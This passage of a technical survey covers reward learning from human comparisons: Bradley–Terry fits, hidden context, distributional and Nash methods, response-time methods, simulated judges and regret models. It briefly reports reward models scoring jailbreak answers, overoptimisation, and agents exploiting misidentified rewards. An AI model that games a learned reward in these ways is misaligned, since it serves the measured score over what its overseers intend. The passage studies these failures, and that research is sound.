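This undermines a common rule for choosing which pairs to label. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about the gap when judges split evenly. But judges also split evenly when they can't see the difference and answer at random. Labeling more contested pairs could therefore mean collecting more random answers. Giving judges more time, better information or an assistant that points out what to check would raise attention itself, though Xing leaves experiments on this to future work.

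### Judges who want different things

A single judge with perfect attention can still be unrepresentative. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judge's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or which of two instructions the judge was following. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families. Some of the chatbot's answers mention the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students.

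Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes, and they value two answers as follows:

| Answer | High-income students | Low-income students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Leaves it out | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

If every student picks the answer they value more, 80% choose the one without the grant. The reward model therefore scores that answer higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, even though mentioning the grant is better on average.

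If the low-income students valued the information at 1 instead of 10, the average for mentioning the grant would drop to 7.4, and leaving it out would be better on average. But every student would still make the same choices, so an algorithm that receives only those choices would have to give the same ranking in both cases and would be wrong in one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no algorithm can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone.

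With more than two responses, the fit may not follow the majority either. If every pair is equally common in the data, it ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. This is because, at the best fit, each response's total predicted wins equal its actual wins, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. This also explains the reversal in Xing's example. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%, so it ranks above A.

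A known weakness of Borda count, an old voting rule, is that the result depends on what else is on the ballot. Suppose the dataset also contains four worse-written versions of the answer about the grant. All students prefer the original to these versions, but high-income students still prefer the answer without the grant to all five, and low-income students prefer any of the five to the answer without it. The answer without the grant wins 80% of the time against each of the others. The original answer about the grant wins 20% of the time against that answer and 100% against the four worse versions, for an average of 84%. It now ranks first, although no student has changed their mind. Adding four worse-written versions of the answer without the grant as well would return that answer to first place.

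Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives judges an incentive to misreport what they like. A high-income student who understood the effect could pretend to prefer the poor copies to the original, which would lower the original's count.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If the variation in how people value a response has the same distribution for every response, and is independent between responses, then under mild conditions the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average value. Random errors of judgement may vary in this way. Opinions in the grant example don't, because people differ far more about the answer that omits the grant than about the one that mentions it.

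*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each judge follows a personal Bradley–Terry model. Each judge assigns every option a value between 0 and 1, and the log odds of preferring one option to another equal the gap in value times a multiplier. With a multiplier of 5, a judge who sees a gap of 1 picks their favourite 99% of the time, and a judge who sees a gap of 0.2 does so 73% of the time. The first judge's preference is five times as strong, but their choices are only about twice as far from an even split. When choices are pooled, people with strong preferences therefore have less influence on the percentages than the strength of their preferences warrants.

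Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method achieves. If each judge makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about half the multiplier, which is about 2.5 here. For large multipliers, fitting a reward model gives at least about twice this minimum. Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model, as developers do in practice, can make the distortion grow exponentially with the multiplier. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller.

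### Scores with a spread

One reply is to let a reward model record disagreement. In the distributional models that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, each response gets a range of possible values. In the simplest version this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the chance of preferring A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

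where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's old model with a separate spread for each item.

One test of the method used HH-RLHF, in which some judges compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model was not told which criterion the judges had used. In models trained on only one criterion, the response itself explained 89% (helpfulness) or 77% (harmlessness) of the variation in value. This fell to 53% in the model trained on the combined data, so the method did detect the effect of the missing criterion.

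The spread can also be used to score answers more cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. A distributional model that allowed curves of any shape did so 32% of the time when they compared average values, but only 13% when they scored each answer at the value it had a 1% chance of falling below. With this cautious scoring, the model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

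This method can warn that people disagree, but the impossibility result still applies to it. In the two-answer example, 80% of students prefer the answer that leaves the grant out, so any bell curves that fit their choices must give that answer the higher mean. The method also can't fully correct for varying attention, because each spread is tied to a single response, while attention depends on which two responses are compared. No means and spreads in the formula above reproduce the 60%, 60% and 88% in Xing's example.

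The spreads themselves are also ambiguous. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, resolve this with two extra yes-or-no labels on single responses, recording whether the response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at τ₁ and τ₂, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two pass rates, then

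$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

In this example, the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements place a response above the low bar and 50% above the high one, then *z*₁ is 1 and *z*₂ is 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 1. If the rates are 98% and 2%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is only 0.24, because nearly all judgements place the response between the bars.

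The formulas hold only if values follow a bell curve and people all apply the same two bars. People also have to judge single responses, which comparisons were meant to avoid. In their main experiments, Fang and colleagues took the labels from another reward model or a language model acting as judge. On one dataset, labels from a language model raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 72% to 80%, but accuracy on a test of human preferences fell from 59% to 58%. Some of the gain may therefore come from copying a stronger judge rather than from a better account of human disagreement.

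### Policies that win comparisons

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces scores with a *general preference model*, which takes two responses together and predicts the chance that a random person prefers one to the other. This model can represent preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a third of judges rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

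This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward function can agree with every majority if and only if there is no such cycle. Xing's example contains none, so scores that agree with all three majorities exist, but the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't produce them. Liu and colleagues also prove that if at least three judges draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real judges may be less prone to cycles, since most people agree that gibberish is worse than a good answer.

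Without scores, "best" needs a new definition. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each write a response and the one people prefer wins. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy gives each response a third of the time. Against an opponent that always answers A, this policy ties when it also answers A, wins a third of the time with B and wins two thirds of the time with C. That averages to one half, which is the most any policy can guarantee.

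Reinforcement learning can find the solution with only one policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sample several responses from the policy, compare them with each other, and reward each by the share of comparisons it wins. A response's reward therefore changes as its competitors improve. If some reward function explains all the preferences, the method reaches the same policy as ordinary training.

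In Xing's example, the equilibrium policy always answers A, which is correct. In the admissions example, it always leaves out the grant, no matter how many poor copies are added to the dataset, because the answer without the grant beats each of the others 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the policy mixes its answers exactly when no response beats every other by a majority, so it doesn't mix here, and the low-income students get nothing. Gölz and colleagues find that the method's distortion is about half the multiplier, which is the lowest that any method can guarantee, and that a limit on the KL divergence doesn't make it worse. But the method recovers only what people choose, so if a default leads most judges to the wrong response, the policy learns to give that response.

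*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises the equilibrium as too pessimistic, since it is designed for the worst possible opponent and a chatbot doesn't obviously have one. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), general preference models remain vulnerable to *overoptimisation*, in which further training raises the measured score while true quality falls. As a compromise, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes an ordinary ranking for general quality and a separate cyclic part for style, such as brevity, which assumes that people's preferences divide this way.

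### Timing the judges

The impossibility results apply to methods that use comparisons alone, but a computer can easily record how long each comparison takes as well. Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a barrier for one of the two options. The larger the gap in value between the options, the sooner this happens. If the times are ignored, the drift-diffusion model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

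Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a convenient consequence of this model. Count a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and place the barriers at a distance of 1. Then

$$\text{gap in reward} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

On this scale, judges pick the better option 98.2% of the time when the gap is 2 and 99.97% when it is 4. It takes many choices to distinguish these two gaps, but the average decision time falls by almost half, from 0.48 to 0.25. For reward models that score a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimates grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are available, and much more slowly when decision times are available too. They assume that all judges share one reward function. They also need to separate decision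 time from reading time, which is harder with text because long answers take longer to read.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) allows preferences to differ between judges. It weights each choice by its speed and proves that the weighted average converges to the average gap in value, even if each judge is anonymous and chooses only once. In the admissions example, low-income students would choose quickly and high-income students slowly, so the method could show that mentioning the grant is better on average.

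That depends on everyone being equally cautious, because the proof places the barriers at the same distance for all judges. If low-income students took longer because more was at stake for them, the method would underestimate how much they cared. Echenique and colleagues tested it on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. On a measure where 1 means the estimated preferences point in exactly the right direction, their method scored 0.998, against about 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry left little room for improvement, so the test is weak evidence about harder cases. The standard preference datasets for language models don't include response times, so the method has not yet been tested on the kind of data it is meant for.

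Response times may not reveal hidden differences either. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between pairs of tilted bars. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but the average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Those differences were visible, whereas a judge who never notices the wrong dose gathers no evidence about it and could take as long as someone choosing between two equally good answers.

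## Experiments in which the true reward is known

The proofs mostly concern unlimited comparisons, but a real judge may make only a few hundred. To find out how well a method works with so few, researchers take a task that already has a reward function, such as the score in a video game, and hide it from the agent. A judge compares clips, the algorithm fits a reward model to the answers, and the agent trains on that model. The researchers then measure how much of the hidden reward the agent collects and compare that with the amount collected by an agent trained directly on the hidden reward.

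The judge can be a person or a program. A program with access to the hidden reward can pick the clip with the higher total, at almost no cost. (For text, where there is no true reward to hide, researchers sometimes use a large reward model in its place.)

### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in 2017, on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Their system runs three processes at the same time:

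1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to the judge.
3. The system fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far (for Atari, to the latest 3,000).

The loss is the one described earlier, with each clip's score summed over its steps. A robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps, so one answer comparing two clips can adjust the predicted reward of up to 120 steps.

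The assumption that one answer in ten is random also limits the loss from a mistake. If the judge picks a clip that the model scores 10 points lower than the other, the loss under the plain formula is about 10. Under the assumption, no answer has a probability below 5%, so the loss can't exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.

The reward model is an *ensemble* of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the comparisons. The system puts their outputs on the same scale and averages them. For each network, it also holds back about 37% of the comparisons for validation, and it adjusts a penalty on large weights so that the loss on these stays 10% to 50% higher than on the comparisons used for fitting. The penalty helps limit the gaps between scores.

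The system also uses the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to have compared. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and keeps those with the highest variance between the networks' predictions. Suppose the three networks give clip A a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning one comparison, and all give it a 50% chance in another. The average is 50% both times, but the variance is 0.11 for the first pair and zero for the second, where the networks agree that the clips are about equally good. Because they disagree about the first pair, any answer will be evidence against at least one of them.

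A task can reveal its goal in other ways. Many simulators end the run when a robot falls over, and Atari games show the score on the screen. Christiano and colleagues removed the early endings, usually replacing them with a penalty in the hidden reward, and blacked out the score. They also dropped the robots' penalty for using large forces, because a judge can't see forces in a clip.

### Seven hundred labels for a robot, 5,500 for a game

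With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the hidden reward across the robot tasks, although training was less stable. Human comparisons ranged from half as effective as simulated ones to equally effective, depending on the task. On Ant, a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked clearly better, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The hidden reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful for learning.

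With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that the learned reward gives credit earlier, for any behaviour that is usually followed by high reward. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add that the scale of the rewards or a setting that encourages exploration might explain the difference.

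The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 comparisons from a simulated judge, agents matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward in *BeamRider* and *Pong*. They learned *Seaquest* and *Qbert* more slowly but eventually came near that level. In *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* they improved a lot but never reached it. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game did about as well as those trained with the simulated judge, or slightly worse, in most games. In *Qbert*, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

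In the racing game *Enduro*, by contrast, the agent trained on human comparisons beat the one trained with the same algorithm on the true score. An agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the true reward, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human labels cost about $36, for five hours at the US minimum wage, and that the computing cost about $25. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the others average three to five, and one of the researchers judged the clips for two of the robots. The contractors had detailed instructions. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to prefer the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to use its height to break ties. The experiment therefore shows that people can convey a goal by choosing between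 clips when someone has told them the goal.

The researchers also taught agents three behaviours that had no hidden reward, and judged the clips themselves. A backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, running on one leg took 800 comparisons, and driving level with the other cars in *Enduro* took about 1,300. Videos of the agents are the only evidence that they learned these behaviours.

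### What each part contributes

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time, using the simulated judge. In one version they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the reward model afterwards. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and its rallies repeated the same sequence of shots for an extremely long time. An untrained agent loses nearly every point, so the reward model presumably learned from the early clips that missing the ball is bad, but learned little about how to win. The agent optimised the part of the goal that the model had captured. This is the coverage problem from the proofs, and collecting comparisons throughout training reduces it.

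In another version, the simulated judge gave the true total reward for each clip, and the network learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than learning from comparisons, even though a total carries more information than a choice between two clips. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the scale of the rewards varies so much that the totals are hard to predict. On Atari, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither approach was consistently better.

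Comparing single frames instead of clips made learning on the robot tasks much less efficient. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. The researchers chose clips of one to two seconds, partly because shorter ones took people almost as long to judge. Choosing queries by disagreement had mixed results, and on some tasks random queries worked better.

### Simulated judges with faults

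A simulated judge that never errs makes the problem too easy, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around judges with specific faults. All of them start from one formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}, \qquad R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

Here *r*ₜ is the hidden reward at step *t* of a clip with *H* steps. The number β sets how consistent the judge is, and γ sets how well the judge remembers the start of the clip. When γ is 1, the judge weights every step equally.

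| Judge | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with more hidden reward (β is infinite) |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula (β is 1) |
| Mistake | Acts like Oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the totals differ by less than a tenth of what the policy earns in an average clip |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns that tenth |
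| Myopic | Gives more weight to later steps (γ is 0.9) |

In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten account for about 65% of the Myopic judge's verdict.

The benchmark has two walking tasks and two tasks for a robot arm. Its main measure is the hidden reward an agent earns, divided by what an agent trained on that reward earns. Lee and colleagues tested an updated version of the 2017 method and a newer one, PEBBLE, which recalculates the reward for all the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods worked fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, and often poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

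Stoc chooses between clips according to the formula that the methods fit. The earlier proofs imply that its answers would reveal more about the reward than Oracle's if comparisons were unlimited, but with a limited number, its errors hurt more than they helped. On the four-legged robot, Equal and Skip taught the agent better than Oracle did. Oracle answers with the same confidence whether one clip is far better or only slightly better, so forcing it to choose between nearly equal clips may push their scores too far apart.

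Lee and colleagues also tried a method similar to the 10% allowance, training the network to predict a 95% probability, instead of 100%, that the chosen clip is preferred. This barely helped on a walking robot with the Mistake judge. Later work on noisy preferences, including *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), reuses these simulated judges, so their faults have become a standard definition of human error in this field.

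### Choosing what to ask

On the four-legged robot, Lee and colleagues found that choosing pairs by disagreement between networks, or by how close one network's prediction was to 50%, worked better than choosing at random. The Equal judge called more of these pairs ties, but the agents learned more from them. Choosing pairs to cover as wide a range of behaviour as possible was no better than choosing at random.

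Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested choosing queries by disagreement in *offline* learning, where the agent learns only from recordings of earlier behaviour. Disagreement beat random choice on four of the five tasks they had selected as suitable. In a small maze, for example, the agent reached 94% of the performance it would get from the true reward, against 78% with random queries. On the task where random queries did better, which involves merging traffic, they reached 110%, against 89% with disagreement. These figures are averages of only three runs.

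If the available clips all look alike, comparing them reveals little about the reward, even when pairs are chosen by ensemble disagreement. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2026) argue in *PB²* that this is usually the case, because a policy that maximises the current reward model keeps producing similar behaviour. They also found that the networks in an ensemble grow too similar to fix this. When they gave each of several agents a different network from the ensemble to maximise, the agents' paths overlapped heavily, and the method performed much like QPA, an existing method with one agent and no measure of uncertainty.

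Their remedy is to train three agents on one reward model and pay two of them to be different. A separate network, the *discriminator*, looks at a state and guesses which agent was in it. Each of the two agents then maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \ln q(i \mid s)$$

where *r̂* is the learned reward and *q*(*i* | *s*) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the right agent, number *i*. If the discriminator can only guess, *q* is 1/3 and its logarithm is −1.1. If it is 95% sure, the logarithm is −0.05. With λ at 0.25, the value for the walking robots, becoming recognisable is worth about 0.26 per step. An agent receives this bonus only while it earns at least 90% of the learned reward that the third agent earns, and the third agent ignores the bonus altogether. The judge compares clips from different agents, which are easier to tell apart.

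In one navigation task, four comparisons led both this method and QPA to wrongly favour the upper left of the map. After 20 comparisons, the QPA agent was still stuck there, while this method's three agents had found the way to the real goal.

The average results are less uniform. With a perfect judge, Driss and colleagues found the two methods comparable on walking robots. When the judge instead answered at random whenever two totals were within 10% of each other, their method scored about 750 on one robot, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. In the navigation task, their method averaged −211 after four comparisons, compared with −406 for QPA, but after ten comparisons QPA was slightly ahead, with −112 compared with −127. In a maze, their method came last of five with eight comparisons and first with 20. The navigation and maze figures come from five runs each, which varied widely.

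The advantage with an unreliable judge also depends on how the judge errs. The judge here makes mistakes only when two clips earn nearly the same reward, so a method that produces very different clips avoids most of the errors. The method would help less with a judge who overlooks a large difference, such as the wrong dose in Xing's example.

### Long tasks and circular preferences

Instead of a reward function, an experimenter can hide a preference rule that no reward function fits. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) did this with a walking robot. The rule ranks walking tall above walking fast, walking fast above walking steadily, and walking steadily above walking tall. The best policy spends a third of its time on each, as with the three responses in the Condorcet cycle.

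The method of Swamy and colleagues, which rewards behaviour for beating the policy's other behaviour, can handle such cycles. But it compares whole runs, and a run here can last 2,048 steps, so every step in a run receives the same average signal. Colaço Carr and colleagues compare single steps instead. If *M* is positive when the first of two steps is preferable and negative when the second is, the reward for a step is

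$$c(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big)$$

where *x*(*s′*, *a′*) is how often the current policy takes action *a′* in state *s′*. A step thus earns reward for being better than the policy's typical step. When the researchers lengthened the stretch over which they averaged the signal, performance fell in most tasks.

Most of their experiments gave the algorithms the true preferences. In a further test, they fitted an ensemble of three preference models to 100,000 simulated comparisons and used it for training instead. On 11 ordinary tasks with a hidden reward, the new method learned faster than Swamy and colleagues' on eight and slower on one. It also learned faster on both tasks with circular preferences.

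This is good evidence that the new algorithm makes better use of a preference model, but weaker evidence about learning such a model from people. The clips came from runs in which the same algorithm had trained on the true preferences, so they already showed much of the behaviour the agent needed to learn about. Christiano and colleagues' agents had to find that behaviour themselves, and on the robot tasks they had less than a hundredth as many comparisons.

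### Good policies and wrong rewards

An agent may collect a lot of true reward without having learned much about it. Shin and colleagues tested this on standard offline tasks by replacing the true reward with a constant, either its average or zero. The table shows how much true reward the resulting policies collected.

| Task and recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
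|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, moderately skilled | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 |
| Medium maze, trips to random places | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

On the first two tasks, training with a constant reward, which contains no information about the goal, worked about as well as training with the true one. Many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings, so a policy trained on recordings of competent running will also run. Only tasks like the maze, where the recordings show many different goals, can test the reward model. Shin and colleagues chose their five tasks for this reason.

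When the agent acts during training, as it ordinarily does, its policy and the reward model develop together, so the reward model may guide that policy well at each stage without being right in general. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, letting the original agent practise longer between rounds of comparisons improved its performance but worsened the new agent's.

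The failure probably came from the choice of clips to compare. Once the original agent had practiced for a long time, nearly all the clips showed good running, so the reward model had little evidence about the clumsy movements a new agent starts with. Potential shaping can't explain the failure, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. Lee and colleagues plotted learned rewards against true ones and found that they matched reasonably well, but they used runs of the trained policy, where a reward model is most likely to be accurate.

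In a second environment, the agent had to stay inside one of two rooms. Some new agents trained on a single network earned almost no reward, because the network gave high rewards to rarely shown places outside the room. With an ensemble of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents had done equally well with one network or five, so the difference would not have shown up in the usual test, which evaluates only the original agents.

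A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons can also be misleading. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot-arm tasks, then used those models to train policies.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
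|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance becomes negative and keeps decreasing as the spoon moves past the mouth, so the policy carried the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun.

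In each case, the learned reward was higher for the failed policies than for the successful ones, so reinforcement learning had optimized it as intended. The reward model was accurate on the kind of behaviour in its data, but training moved the policy away from that behaviour. Tien and colleagues collected all their comparisons in advance, as in the *Pong* experiment, and suggest that asking for new comparisons during training would help.

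### Judges who fit the model

McKinney and colleagues drew their simulated answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, using the true reward, and then fitted the same formula to those answers. Other experimenters use a judge who always picks the clip with the higher total reward, which is the same formula with β set to infinity. In both cases, all the answers are based on a single reward function, and a clip's value is the sum of the rewards at each step. In most of these experiments, the reward model also receives the information that the true reward depends on.

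The faults that *B-Pref* gives its simulated judges mostly keep this structure. Even the Myopic judge only weights the steps differently. None of the judges chooses by an overall impression of a clip, and all of them use the same reward. These experiments can therefore show that an algorithm fails even when its assumptions about judges are nearly right, as happened with Mistake and Stoc. An algorithm that succeeds in them may still fail with people who choose in some other way.

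Using human judges removes some of these assumptions, but few of the experiments do so. Shin and colleagues asked six people to teach an agent to reach a particular place in the medium maze. The agent scored 122.6 with queries chosen by disagreement, compared with 134.6 with the true reward. The researchers had told the participants what to teach, as with Christiano's contractors.

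## Studies of how people make comparisons

A simulated judge is programmed to pick the clip with more reward, but people may consider other things. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people judge decisions as well as results. In its example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car scraping a wall as it swerves away. Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, yet most people would probably prefer the second clip.

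### Two models of choice

The Bradley–Terry model, as researchers usually apply it to clips, assumes that people go by *partial return*, the total reward collected during the clip. If Σ(A) is the partial return of clip A, the log odds of picking A over B are Σ(A) − Σ(B). Knox and colleagues propose that people go by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V\*(*s*) be the most reward an agent can still collect from state *s*. If each action always has the same result, then

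$$\text{regret}(A) = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\Sigma(A) + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

The choice formula keeps its shape, but the clip with less regret is now the favourite:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A))}}$$

For example, if a robot on a grid gets a reward of −1 for each step and its goal is five steps away, V\* is −5 at the start.

| Clip | Partial return | V\* at the end | Regret |
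|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

Under the partial-return model, judges split 50–50. Under the regret model, 98% prefer the robot that approaches the goal.

When outcomes depend on chance, the general regret model compares each action's expected return with the best action's, and ignores the actual outcome. A lottery winner has a high partial return, but buying the ticket was still a bad bet. Regret is more informative in one respect, because it can show whether a gamble is worth taking. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, a person who judged outcomes perfectly revealed only their order, which wasn't enough to determine whether to gamble. If the person instead judges regret perfectly, they rank winning and losing the gamble equally, and prefer both to the safe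 action exactly when gambling is the better decision. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free comparisons by regret always determine the best policies.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online about a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. They learned that the van earns $50 for reaching its destination and loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and that either event ends the run. Each move costs $1 or $2, depending on the road surface. Coins add $1, and roadblocks subtract $1. Participants drove the van on practice maps and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers dropped anyone who scored poorly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

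The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answers people gave. The regret model still leaves much of the variation unexplained, though part of that is unavoidable because participants could call two clips equal. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, people still tended to favour the clip that left the van better placed, which partial return can't explain.

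The choice of model also affected the learned reward. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. But the researchers had collected a second batch of clips, some of which ended early, purely to help the partial-return model. Without this batch, the partial-return model produced policies worse than driving at random.

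These participants knew exactly what every event was worth, so the study shows how people turn known values into choices. Judging by regret also requires some idea of the best behaviour. Knox and colleagues deliberately chose a map on which bad moves are obvious but the best route often isn't, and the regret model still fitted better. People judging a task they barely understand might have to rely on what they can see in the clip.

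### Mistaking advantage for reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that methods which assume partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation. They use the *optimal advantage*, which is what an action gains or loses compared with the best action in the same state:

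$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and behaving as well as possible afterwards. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. A clip's regret is the negative of the sum of its actions' advantages.

A method that assumes partial return fits a number to each step so that the sums over clips explain the choices. When the choices depend on regret, these numbers are the optimal advantages. In the grid example, every step has a true reward of −1, but the method learns 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. It then gives the agent these numbers as if they were rewards.

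Using the inferred advantages as a reward doesn't change which policies are best if the best action in every state scores exactly 0. The most an agent can then collect is 0, and it can do so only by always taking a best action. The change is a case of potential shaping, with V\* as the potential, and it can speed up training because each step's reward immediately shows whether the action was right. In tests on 100 simulated grids, agents learned faster from the inferred advantages than from the true reward. The agents didn't strictly need reinforcement learning, since taking the highest-scoring action in each state would have been enough.

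Comparisons of equally long clips don't determine what constant is added to every step's score, but that constant can change how the agent behaves. If the fitting happens to add 1.5 to every step, a step towards the goal scores 1.5 and a step away scores −0.5. The agent then earns 1 for each round trip, so it keeps walking back and forth and never reaches the goal. Subtracting a constant can instead encourage the agent to end the run early.

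Knox and colleagues compared an agent trained on the inferred advantages as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action. They did 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated judges who followed the regret model. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers correctly predicted which agent would do better, based on whether the agent could earn a positive total by moving in a loop. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a run brought the best score in each state closer to 0, but did not remove the bias completely.

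They also use the idea to reinterpret the training of chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if judges go by partial return, because a clarifying question may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer. If judges go by regret, the score already reflects how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, so maximising it makes sense. The training code would be the same either way. But the evidence for regret comes from people watching a van, and a judge of chatbot replies may not think about later turns.

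### Teaching people to fit the model

Instead of changing the model to fit people, researchers can try to get people to fit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this in three ways, mostly with the delivery van:

- **Displayed information.** The screen showed each clip's partial return or its regret, but the researchers didn't tell participants to use the number.
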